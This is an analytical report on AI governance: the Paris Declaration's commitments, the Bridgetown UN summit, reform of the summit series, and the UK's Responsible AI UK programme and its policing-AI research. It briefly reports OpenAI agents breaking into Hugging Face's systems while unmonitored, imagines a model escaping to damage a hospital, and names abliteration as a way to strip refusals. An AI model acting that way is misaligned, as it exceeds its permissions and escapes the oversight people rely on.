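The nine governments that signed do not include the United States, China or India, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussion. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign either. All four had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which the Paris signatories cite as part of the groundwork for their own text. Only five of the twenty Seoul companies signed the Paris text: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some other Paris signatories do work that has little to do with the risks under discussion. Synthesia, for instance,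 makes software for producing videos with artificial presenters.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed, a few months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Britain, France and Japan had stayed out of the Call in September but joined in Paris. The new declaration covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so Britain's signature is consistent with its complaint in February 2025 that the Paris Statement was too weak on national security. Britain also signed without the United States this time. Simply following Washington therefore does not explain the decision, though it could explain Britain's behaviour at the earlier summits in Paris and New Delhi. Britain also had a different prime minister by then, however.

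### What the Paris Declaration requires

The signatories grouped their promises under the headings of evaluation, responsibility, and information sharing. The promises vary widely in strength. Some commit a government or company to an act that an outsider could later check, while in others the signatories only "recognize" or "acknowledge" something.

| Subject | Who promises | What they accept | What an outsider could check |
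|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Governments, researchers and developers | To establish one, building on existing frameworks | Whether it exists, though there is no deadline |
| Evaluation results | All signatories | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Whether findings appear and the repository opens |
| Safety standards | All signatories | To ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | Compliance, where an authority has set a standard |
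| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Whether each model comes with this information |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | To support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little, because the developer can judge what is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers | To build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control | Whether a company has one and can demonstrate it |
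| Removal of safeguards | Developers | To "acknowledge the risk" | Nothing |
| Company governance | Developers | To recognise the importance of monitoring and internal testing, and to work on a clear structure | Very little |
| Legal liability | Governments | To "recognize the need" for clear laws on large-scale damage | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | All signatories | To "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | Nothing |
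| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure and confidential channels | Whether each government has opened one |

The common evaluation framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from models that are more autonomous or pursue the wrong goals. The signatories expect the renamed network of safety institutes to help make results comparable between countries.

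A standard format will solve only part of that problem. If institutes still test in different ways, identical tables could make their results look more comparable than they are. The signatories also promised common methods, which would help more but will take longer to agree on. Because they will publish only "non-sensitive" findings, the public will probably learn least about the most dangerous capabilities. That limit is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help an attacker. But a sparse repository could then mean either that institutes are withholding findings or that they are doing little testing.

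**National standards.** The effect of the declaration's toughest-sounding promise, "strict compliance", depends on whether a national authority has set or recognised rigorous standards, and the signatories did not promise to set any. In the EU, the promise adds little because the AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, whose government did not sign, and it is unclear whether a state law such as California's SB 53 would count as a standard from a "national" authority. Governments and companies make the promise jointly ("We commit to ensure"), so it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for a failure.

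The Paris text is weaker on outside testing than the Call for Control. In September, leaders wanted mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for evaluators. In November, developers agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models could keep this promise without changing anything. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed both texts. The Paris wording may be weaker because the companies there had to accept it themselves.

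Developers committed to build shutdown mechanisms for models in training and internal use as well as for released products. Including unreleased models is useful because the model that broke into Hugging Face was still under evaluation. A shutdown mechanism alone would not have been enough in that case, since somebody has to notice a problem before using it and OpenAI was not monitoring the model. The developers did not say what should trigger a shutdown or how quickly they should be able to carry one out.

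The promise covers only operations "within their control". If a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the company cannot switch it off. Users can also remove the safeguards. One method, abliteration, alters the model's internal workings so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers acknowledged this danger but did not promise to address it. They added, correctly, that open models also benefit research, innovation and safety. A firmer clause would have been awkward for Mistral, which releases the weights of some of its models, and for Hugging Face, which hosts models released by others.

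The clause on incidents is surprisingly weak, given that the signatories had begun by agreeing on the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including incident reporting. They called rapid alert systems essential, but then only recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Suppose a Canadian company is testing a model that gets out and damages a hospital's computers in Norway. The declaration both governments signed does not specify which government the company should inform, how soon, or whether the incident is serious enough to report. It also leaves open who should pay for the damage. Governments only recognised that laws should make this clear, including when harm crosses a border.

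**Whistleblowers.** The governments' most definite promise was to offer confidential channels that employees and others with reasonable grounds can use to report systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". An outsider could check by early 2027 which of the nine governments had a channel and what protection it gave. The main gap is that many of the people with the most to report work in California. But a British channel could in principle help Google DeepMind's London staff, even though Google did not sign, because governments made this promise, not employers.

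The signatories committed no money to these promises. Governments will have to pay for the repository, the reporting channel and competent evaluators from their own budgets.

### Whether the declaration has teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, objected that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc singled out the lack of shared limits on risk as a large omission.

The Paris agreement is a step back from Seoul in one respect, because it does not say when companies would stop a model. In Seoul, companies promised to set their own danger thresholds and, in extreme cases, to stop at them. In Paris, they agreed to be able to stop a model, but they neither set a common threshold for doing so nor repeated the Seoul promise.

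In the declaration's defence, the common framework could still include limits once governments and companies have negotiated it, and demanding them on 9 November might only have reduced the number of signatories. But the difficulty of measuring risk does not explain the declaration's other defects. The signatories could have set a date for opening the repository, or required companies to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days. CeSIA's objection therefore seems right about the text as it stands.

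In a video message on 23 November, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the declaration's principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This would put pressure on Google and Meta, which do a lot of business in the countries that signed. The declaration would also hardly be voluntary, because companies could not sell anything without agreeing to it. France would probably need the rest of the EU to agree, and the US government would probably object.

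Britain has meanwhile pursued the subject through other channels. On 12 November, it and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, including on security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The United States, China and India, the three most important governments missing from the Paris Declaration, all belong to the G20, so this would bring them in but also give each of them a chance to weaken the standards.

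### Bridgetown

The United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 delegates came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave several reasons for meeting. Leading developers were warning about their own systems, some of which had behaved in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". Recent outages and cyberattacks had also exposed weaknesses in the digital systems that countries depend on. The outages are the weaker part of this argument, because networks can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

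Guterres was also concerned about inequality between countries. Most governments cannot test a frontier model, and a model that is safe in English may be less safe in a Caribbean creole. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. He thought there was no single way to manage the risks, and wanted countries to be able to check whether systems work safely in local conditions.

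A main result of the summit was Guterres's call for UN members to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. He also urged members to develop the framework within a year and to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

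The other result was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to develop and manage AI. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Xinhua does not report a sum for either purpose. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would need contributions from governments or other donors.

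The proposals on computing would help countries use and build AI as well as test it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that the two go together because a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people. Her argument connects access to safety better than anything in the New Delhi Declaration. However, a pool of processors doesn't give a government access to a company's unreleased models, and evaluators need that access to find dangers before release.

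Mottley also wanted more power for countries that buy AI. When asked, she agreed that a frontier company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to shut out a company's models in an emergency, and argued that the ability to stop should be "a condition of the sale".

Her switch differs from the Paris mechanisms, which leave the decision to the developer. A buyer's switch would protect Barbados if a system used by its own banks or ministries malfunctioned. It would not stop an agent running in another country, which is the more likely source of an attack on a bank. To stop such an agent, Barbados would need the developer, or a government with authority over the developer, to act.

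The September appeal had some influence on the discussion. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres also raised autonomous weapons, which the Paris Declaration does not mention. He repeated his support for a ban and warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to weaponize AI.

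Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework that Guterres wants as "globally inclusive". His deadline is November 2027, five months after the Geneva summit. This is ambitious for such a framework, given that the American delegation in New Delhi totally rejected global governance of AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

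## How well the summit format works

The host of an AI summit decides most of what happens there. It picks the theme, draws up the guest list and has its own officials run the negotiations. The series is not based on a treaty and has no permanent secretariat (a standing office that runs meetings and keeps records). No government has to report at one summit on how it followed up on the previous one.

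This looseness helped get the series started. Prime ministers put more effort into a meeting that suits their own country, and their negotiators can use the meeting's prestige to get commitments from others. In a January 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin School, Velasco and colleagues credit the format with securing commitment from top politicians, but they admit that determined leaders in Britain and France may deserve the credit instead.

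The drawback is that the subject changes with the host. Severe risks dominated at Bletchley but got little attention in Paris and none in the New Delhi Declaration. The British defence think tank RUSI, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, described the Paris summit as a turn to "boosterism". New themes can be worthwhile, and the companies would probably not have made their promise on neglected languages at another summit focused on severe risks. But some work, such as checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, takes several years, and nobody does it in a year when the host is interested in something else.

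The summits are also getting further apart. Velasco and colleagues recommended one a year. About six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva will be sixteen months. The Hugging Face break-in and the release of Astra have already happened in that gap, so governments that wanted to respond together in autumn 2026 had to arrange separate meetings.

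### The Oxford proposals

The January 2025 memo has 30 authors from American, European, Canadian and Chinese institutions. They consulted organisers of earlier summits, and their main proposal is to split the series into two tracks.

Track 1 would deal only with governing the most capable AI systems. Governments would qualify by criteria such as technical ability or having frontier developers under their jurisdiction. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU, including both the United States and China. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly only as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover uses of AI in the public interest. The host would set its agenda.

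The argument for the split is that a small group can reach firmer agreements, while the wider track keeps the series from seeming exclusive. Countries outside Track 1 would still have a voice in other forums. Two of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably have gained a place in Track 1. That is a reason for caution about the companies' role, although governments can hardly discuss frontier models without the firms that build them.

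The other proposals are about continuity:

- A small permanent team would stay on from one summit to the next, working with staff appointed by each host.
- Governments would choose hosts two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together, as they do in the G20.
- A committee of Track 1 countries would keep an agenda running over several years.
- Ministers and technical experts would meet between summits to discuss new findings and check progress on earlier promises.

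The Seoul commitments show how this might have worked. A permanent team would have kept the list of 16 companies and their deadline. At a technical meeting in autumn 2024, it could have reported that only four had published a framework, giving governments several months to press the rest. The committee could then have put the results on the agenda in Paris. But the memo leaves each host with final authority over what its summit produces, so a host that disliked the topic might still have left it out.

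Velasco and colleagues did not propose a large organisation. It would cost more, and leaders might lose interest in a series they could no longer shape.

In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues, by then a partly different group of 14, reviewed the summit series. It had grown, and governments had named hosts through 2028. But it still relied on informal rules, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat, which they said limited its long-term effect on policy. They again argued for two tracks, a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. Eighteen months after the first memo, governments had done little of what it recommended beyond naming hosts earlier.

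The proposals are not especially expensive, so the obstacle is more likely to be political. Somebody would have to choose the members of Track 1, and every government left out would have a reason to object. A host would also have to give up some freedom in the year when it would benefit most from having it. The series has no body that could adopt the reforms even if most governments supported them.

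The Paris Declaration of November 2026 came from a small meeting on frontier risks that included companies, rather like Track 1. Only five of the 16 proposed members signed it: Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands. A better format would not by itself have brought in the United States or China.

### Smaller meetings or more voices

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, predicted that the meeting would not produce a meaningful agreement on governance, calling it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". Chatham House wants experts and regional groups to work out solutions in small meetings first, then take the proven ones to larger gatherings. It gives the *International AI Safety Report* as an example of how scientists can build trust in evidence across political divides.

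The prediction about New Delhi was right, and the network of safety institutes has worked in much this way, starting with a small pilot test. The second half of the plan is harder, because even if experts agree on a good test for dangerous capabilities, governments with frontier developers still have to adopt it. Chatham House concedes that many efforts are "a non-starter" without American and Chinese support, and that small groups can reproduce the power imbalances of big ones. Even the small Paris meeting in November did not settle when a company should stop a model.

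Civil society groups have nearly the opposite complaint. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) accept that recent hosts have given campaigners and academics more room. They drew over 400 people to their own event in New Delhi. But they say outsiders are mostly invited to speak on panels, not to help set the agenda or make decisions. The organisers excluded civil society entirely on the day Narendra Modi spoke. Late decisions about hosts are a further problem for groups with small budgets. In April 2026, Hickok and colleagues still considered the United Arab Emirates' role in the next two summits unconfirmed.

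There is some evidence that this exclusion affects what summits discuss. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its own AI meeting in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If governments alone draw up the agenda, they may therefore neglect safety.

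Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. This conflicts with the Oxford plan, which would include AI companies in the talks on frontier AI but offers campaigners no comparable role. However, each added participant makes agreement harder, and officials are unlikely to discuss how a model helps build weapons in front of a large audience. Hickok and colleagues cite internet governance as a source of procedures that let outsiders contribute. These might work for a declaration's general principles, but I would not expect them to work for security testing.

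### Washington's objection and the UN's alternative

The American delegation said in New Delhi that it rejected global governance of AI. A serious argument for this position is that most frontier developers are American and Washington can deal with them directly. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Officials also had Anthropic restrict two of its models that year, and no summit has achieved anything comparable.

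However, American officials have no such hold over Chinese developers, and people in other countries bear some of the risk from American models without any say in the decision. Staying out also leaves room for other countries' initiatives. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States seems to object more to bodies that might constrain it than to cooperation itself. It builds its own coalitions, and 34 other countries signed its joint statement on AI opportunity in June.

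Unlike the summits, the United Nations can offer every member a seat by right. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call this the first AI forum in which all 193 member states sat at the same table, but the co-chairs reported delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Even the lower figure is far above the 91 endorsements in New Delhi.

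The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. According to the panel's first report, the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. The UN's universal membership gives those countries a voice, but little leverage over the United States and China. The White House adviser whom the United States sent to the Dialogue spoke about adoption and economic growth.

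The Dialogue is hardly more permanent than the summits. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the panel has a three-year remit. Of the experts who discussed the first session at a forum in July, several saw a real opening for the Global South and others found the talks abstract.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The summit format is hard to judge because it is hard to establish what the summits caused. Velasco and colleagues count the British and American AI safety institutes among the early achievements of the series, but both followed earlier government action. The British institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier models that Britain set up in spring 2023, before Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. The US Commerce Department announced the American institute on the first day of that summit, two days after President Joe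 Biden signed a wide-ranging order on AI.

The same events probably led to both the summit and the institutes. ChatGPT had alarmed ministers, who responded in several ways at once. A researcher could try to isolate the summit's effect by comparing governments that attended with similar ones that did not, but most governments with a strong interest in frontier AI were at Bletchley. Judging by the dates, the summit seems to have affected the timing of the announcements more than the decision to act.

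The case that the summits made a difference is stronger for the network that links the institutes. No government could have founded it alone, and it began work six months after leaders in Seoul agreed to cooperate. The deadline set in Seoul for publishing safety frameworks also seems to have influenced companies, since several published theirs shortly before it. Some may also have been preparing for the EU's code of practice, which experts were drafting at the time.

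### Keeping track of promises

Supporters of the Oxford plan and its civil society critics disagree about who should attend the summits, but both want someone to check whether earlier promises were kept. So far outsiders have done most of this checking. METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute have all tracked the companies' safety frameworks. Governments' promises have had less scrutiny, partly because few include a date or an amount to check.

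Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and campaign groups, pledged in *Building Momentum* to track progress on past and future summit commitments. It wants to be able to say what governments and companies agreed at each summit and "exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. The pledge did not include a date for publishing results.

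Covering the whole series of summits would be useful, because a promise made in Seoul can be forgotten two summits later. But Partnership on AI would be judging some of its own partners, so it would need to publish its criteria and the evidence for each verdict. It also cannot make governments answer its questions. A secretariat working for the governments would be more likely to get answers, though it might be more reluctant to embarrass them.

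### Plans for Geneva

The next summit, at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21–22 June 2027, has two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of the summit's overall coordination in August 2026. Gianotti, a physicist, led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to shape the summit's direction, bring in senior figures from Switzerland and abroad, and suggest initiatives that might come out of it. Many governments pay for CERN's shared scientific work over decades, so her experience there is relevant to a summit series with so little continuity.

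The Swiss federal government plans to spend nearly CHF 6 million on organising the 2027 Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives this as the estimated cost of the main event. It also rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or political results.

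The Swiss plans deal with some of the format's faults better than others:

| Fault | What Switzerland plans | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each host starts again | Switzerland prepared its bid with India, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair before hosting in 2028 | The announced plans include no permanent secretariat |
| Outsiders have little influence | "Road to Geneva", a series of consultations and other events open to businesses, researchers and civil society | Taking part gives nobody a say over the final text |
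| The host sets the agenda | Two broad priorities, which the government has left open to new developments | The Federal Council still sets the direction |
| Frontier risks compete with other topics | Safe use is part of one priority | No separate track for frontier AI |
| Nobody follows up | The government wants partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit | No duty to report, and a cost estimate for the main event only |

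The cooperation with India and the Emirates comes close to the three-host arrangement in the Oxford memo. The consultations are a smaller step. One approved event was C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a one-day conference near Lausanne on how Switzerland can cope with American and Chinese dominance in AI. Such meetings can produce good ideas, but negotiators may not use them.

National interest will shape this summit too. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He also wants international governance of AI to be "minimal", as Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports. Aiming for minimal governance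 might make it easier for the United States to take part, but it lowers the chance of firm commitments on frontier risks.

In October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that Swiss members of parliament from every political group had called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the Geneva summit. In November, the Federal Council opposed a motion for international rules on severe risks, although it shared part of the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Later that month, the member of parliament Gerhard Andrey (2026) wrote in *Parldigi direkt* that Geneva must not end with just a nice group photo.

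The usage data that companies promised in New Delhi is due by the Geneva summit. The Swiss hosts could easily list which companies have published it, which would be an early sign that they take follow-up seriously. France did not publish such a list for the Seoul deadline.

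## Responsible AI UK: grants to universities through a research council

Responsible AI UK, a research programme led by the University of Southampton, is one of Britain's main efforts on responsible AI. UKRI, the public research funder, funds the programme through one large grant to a group of universities. They spend part of it on their own work and award much of the rest to other researchers.

The programme began before the summits. The University of Cambridge's *EPSRC* (2022), a notice to researchers about the call for bids, dates from 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. EPSRC is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which manages the grant for UKRI. The grant started on 1 May 2023. Six weeks later Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, presented it in the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, which put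 Southampton's share at £31 million. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in the same month, after the money had been committed.

Some of Responsible AI UK's people came from an earlier UKRI programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which cost £33 million according to Schneiders's *Selected projects*. Gopal Ramchurn, a Southampton computer scientist, directed that programme's central hub and now runs Responsible AI UK. A companion programme from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), places researchers inside government departments and regulators.

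### Four years or five, £31 million or £35 million

Official descriptions of the programme differ on its length and budget. It was planned to last one month short of five years. UKRI's call for bids, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, set a start date of 1 May 2023 and an end date of 31 March 2028. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* also describes a five-year programme. UKRI's 2024 announcement, *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, gives four years, probably meaning the time remaining, which was then just under four years.

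According to the same announcement, UKRI added £4 million to the programme's £31 million budget in 2024, bringing it to the £35 million that the programme has quoted since.

The minister's figure of £31 million was higher than the single award of up to £25 million that UKRI had offered. The difference probably comes from how British research councils fund universities. They calculate a project's full cost, including a share of buildings and administration, then normally pay 80 per cent of it and leave the university to find the rest. An award of £25 million would be 80 per cent of £31.25 million, and the Cambridge notice gives the total budget as £31.2 million. The minister's figure therefore probably included about £6 million that UKRI was not going to pay.

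Another explanation could be that UKRI also held out the prospect of an extra £5 million for the second year, which would have brought its contribution to £30 million. But Schneiders, who worked on the programme, lists the grant at £26.8 million, closer to the original offer of £25 million. If the first explanation is right, UKRI's direct contribution to the "£35 million" programme is nearer £29 million. The difference is not entirely private money, since universities get some of their income from government block grants.

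UKRI planned to pay £4 million in the first financial year, £6 million in the second and £5 million in each of the last three. The universities could not move money between the first two years, so they had to start spending quickly. They opened their first competition in July 2023, two months after the grant began.

### Who gets the money

UKRI suggested dividing the initial funds into roughly equal thirds. One would pay for the leadership team and its own research, another for research led by the consortium, and the last for smaller competitions and building a wider network. The main awards with published amounts are these:

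| Award | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Three "keystone" projects (2024) | £10.5 million | Large research projects lasting about four years |
| Two "satellite" projects (2024) | £1.4 million | Studies of public opinion on AI, and of responsible AI and productivity |
| First "impact accelerator" projects (2023) | £1.8 million | Turning existing research into things people can use |
| Three enterprise fellowships (2025) | Over £300,000 | Helping academics start companies |
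| Eleven collaboration grants (2026) | Close to £200,000 | Short projects with outside partners |

The keystone and satellite projects make up the £12 million round that UKRI announced in 2024. UKRI had already set aside the £10.5 million for the keystones when the programme began, so adding the £12 million to the £31 million from 2023 counts that £10.5 million twice.

UKRI said the three keystones covered health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. Responsible AI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) omits finance and lists health, law enforcement, cultural heritage, media, the legal profession and education. One keystone, AdSoLve, tests large language models for medical and legal work. Another, PHAWM, builds tools that let people with no technical training audit an AI system, and had released a first version by October 2025. The third, PROBabLE Futures, studies AI in policing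 and the courts.

Responsible AI UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), records more than 370 applications for 23 projects, so about one in sixteen succeeded. The successful applicants included researchers from 28 universities. This spread the money widely, but several hundred other teams spent weeks writing unsuccessful proposals.

It is unclear how much the programme has awarded in total. Its first annual report gives £14.6 million in one place, "over £15m" in another and "over £17 million" in a third, though these figures may cover slightly different things. Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants to support the UK's Mission* (2026) still gave the last figure in January 2026, although the programme had made further awards since the annual report.

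The collaboration grants are small, at about £18,000 each. One supports a team at Warwick that is working with two NHS trusts to evaluate software that drafts clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. Another funds research on how AI affects the gender pay gap. Each grant pays for some workshops or a few months of a junior researcher's time, which is not enough to settle a question as large as the one about pay. The grants make more sense as a way to find out which partnerships deserve a larger award.

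Six skills projects started in September 2024 and finished within about a year. The Open University produced eight free courses on AI and the law, which had drawn over 56,000 views by the 2025 report. A team in Edinburgh wrote a handbook on teaching AI and posted it to every secondary school in Scotland.

The Responsible AI UK fellowships use the term "responsible AI" broadly. One fellow is developing a tool to predict dementia early, and another is developing a system to explain accidents by analysing recordings from autonomous machines, similar to those from an aircraft's black box. The third is using AI to detect damaged bananas. The banana project has the worthwhile aim of reducing food waste and follows the programme's principles for responsible research, but much of it would count as ordinary applied AI under most other funding schemes.

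### AI in policing and the courts

PROBabLE Futures began in May 2024. Northumbria University leads it, with Glasgow, Northampton, Leicester, Newcastle and Cambridge. The project's website puts the budget at £3.4 million, while Northumbria University puts it at £4.2 million. The 80 per cent rule very likely explains this gap too, because £3.4 million is 80 per cent of £4.25 million.

The project starts from the observation that most modern AI produces probabilities, even when its output looks like fact. Marion Oswald, the law professor who leads it, argues that a tool takes in information at one point in the justice system and affects somebody's life at another. She thinks a miscarriage of justice is "only a matter of time".

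For example, a detective might run a blurred photograph through facial recognition software and get back five faces with scores, the highest of them 71 per cent. The detective might then write in the file that the system "identified" a suspect. If the file the prosecutor reads doesn't include the score or the other four faces, the prosecutor could treat a lead as evidence.

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team set out to make the first list of the AI tools that police and courts were using. They divided the justice system into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and assigned each tool to one or more of them. They then classified the tools by what they do with information. "Analysis" means recognising or converting something, such as a face or a recording. "Synthesis"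 means combining data to make a prediction, such as where crimes will happen. "Generation" means producing new content, such as a summary of a statement.

The researchers also recorded each tool's inputs and outputs. A transcription tool turns audio into text, and a summarising tool takes in text and an instruction and produces more text. A police force can therefore feed the first tool's output into the second, and the map helps to show where such connections might happen.

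The information came from public sources and interviews. At the interim stage the team had interviewed 16 people, including nine officers from seven police forces (England and Wales have 43 territorial forces). Some people the team approached refused, ignored the invitation or withdrew, and Taka and colleagues warn that there may be many tools they do not know about.

Interviews continued until January 2026, and the 88-page main report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, came out that June. According to Northumbria University, the researchers identified 70 tools, with 27 in live use and about 34 in trials. Just over half of the 70 came from commercial suppliers. Most of the 70 were for the early stages of a case, when police gather intelligence and investigate. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports, based on the map, that 28 of the tools can generate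 content.

The researchers found benefits in transcription, redaction, crime analysis and some other uses, but only where a force had chosen a tool for a clearly defined problem and tested it properly. They found that the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who checks what the AI produces, often provides little protection in practice. People check a tool less carefully as it improves, so they are more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

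Connecting tools adds to the danger. Suppose one tool transcribes a witness interview, a second summarises the transcript, and a third picks out the evidence for each element of the offence. If each keeps 98 per cent of the important facts it receives, about 6 per cent are lost or wrong after all three steps. A police force that tested each tool separately could miss this combined loss, because each would score 98 per cent.

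The report makes 26 recommendations to the Home Office, the police, prosecutors, judges, suppliers and researchers. They include independent national evaluation of AI tools other than facial recognition, public registers of what is in use, and research on chains of connected tools.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks that large language models could perform and 17 risks, with more than 40 examples of how these could affect a case. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about testing the models, held while the Home Office was setting up PoliceAI, a national centre to expand the use of AI.

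The project is also staging two mock trials that use AI output as evidence, and has held the first. Responsible AI UK brought experts together to prepare for the trials, and the point they raised most often was that the AI is rarely the real problem. The organisers had expected the hardest questions to be about the algorithms.

The £3.4 million project produced a useful map that probably no one else would have made, because police forces buy their tools separately and suppliers have little reason to publish a list of their competitors' products. Statewatch has already used it. The 70 tools are a minimum, though, and the criticism of human checking seems to rest more on what people told the researchers than on measurements of how many errors officers miss. A controlled test of officers' checking would be a natural next step.

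The effect on policing is less certain. Northumbria University says the team wrote a responsible AI checklist with the National Police Chiefs' Council and that forces have received it. This shows that the police were willing to cooperate, but not that any force has rejected or changed a tool because of the checklist. The government has yet to show how many of the 26 recommendations it will adopt.

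The main report appeared three years after the minister announced the programme, and police use of language models grew while the work was under way. But the questions about uncertainty and human checking do not depend on any one model, so the findings should stay useful for longer than a test of a particular product. Unlike the government's AI Security Institute, the researchers did not need early access to a frontier model.

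### What the programme counts

British researchers report the results of their grants through an online system called Researchfish. The Responsible AI UK annual report lists what they had entered by August 2025:

| Type of result | Number recorded |
|---|---|
| Publications | 157 |
| Collaborations and partnerships | 103 |
| Engagement activities | 432 |
| Influences on policy | 36 |
| Artistic and technical products | 14 |
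| Further funding | £1.9 million |

A funder can use these figures to see roughly what kind of activity the money produced and to identify projects that have produced nothing. The figures are a poor guide to quality, because a careful study of 70 police tools and a four-page workshop paper each count as one publication. If a researcher has three grants, the same paper can appear under all of them.

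The figure for "influence on policy" is the easiest to misread, because Researchfish uses the category broadly. It can include a seat on an advisory committee or a response to a public consultation as well as a change in the law. Responsible AI UK has sent the government comments on copyright, human rights and a tool for managing AI. Ramchurn was also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. Such work may matter a good deal, but the figure does not show whether ministers did anything differently because of it.

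The programme estimates that it has secured "at least £3 million" in further funding, but only £1.9 million is recorded in Researchfish. Researchers may have been slow to enter their grants, or the estimate may include things that Researchfish does not. The annual report gives no breakdown. If much of the money came from other public funders, the researchers competed well for it, but some other team probably missed out on funding.

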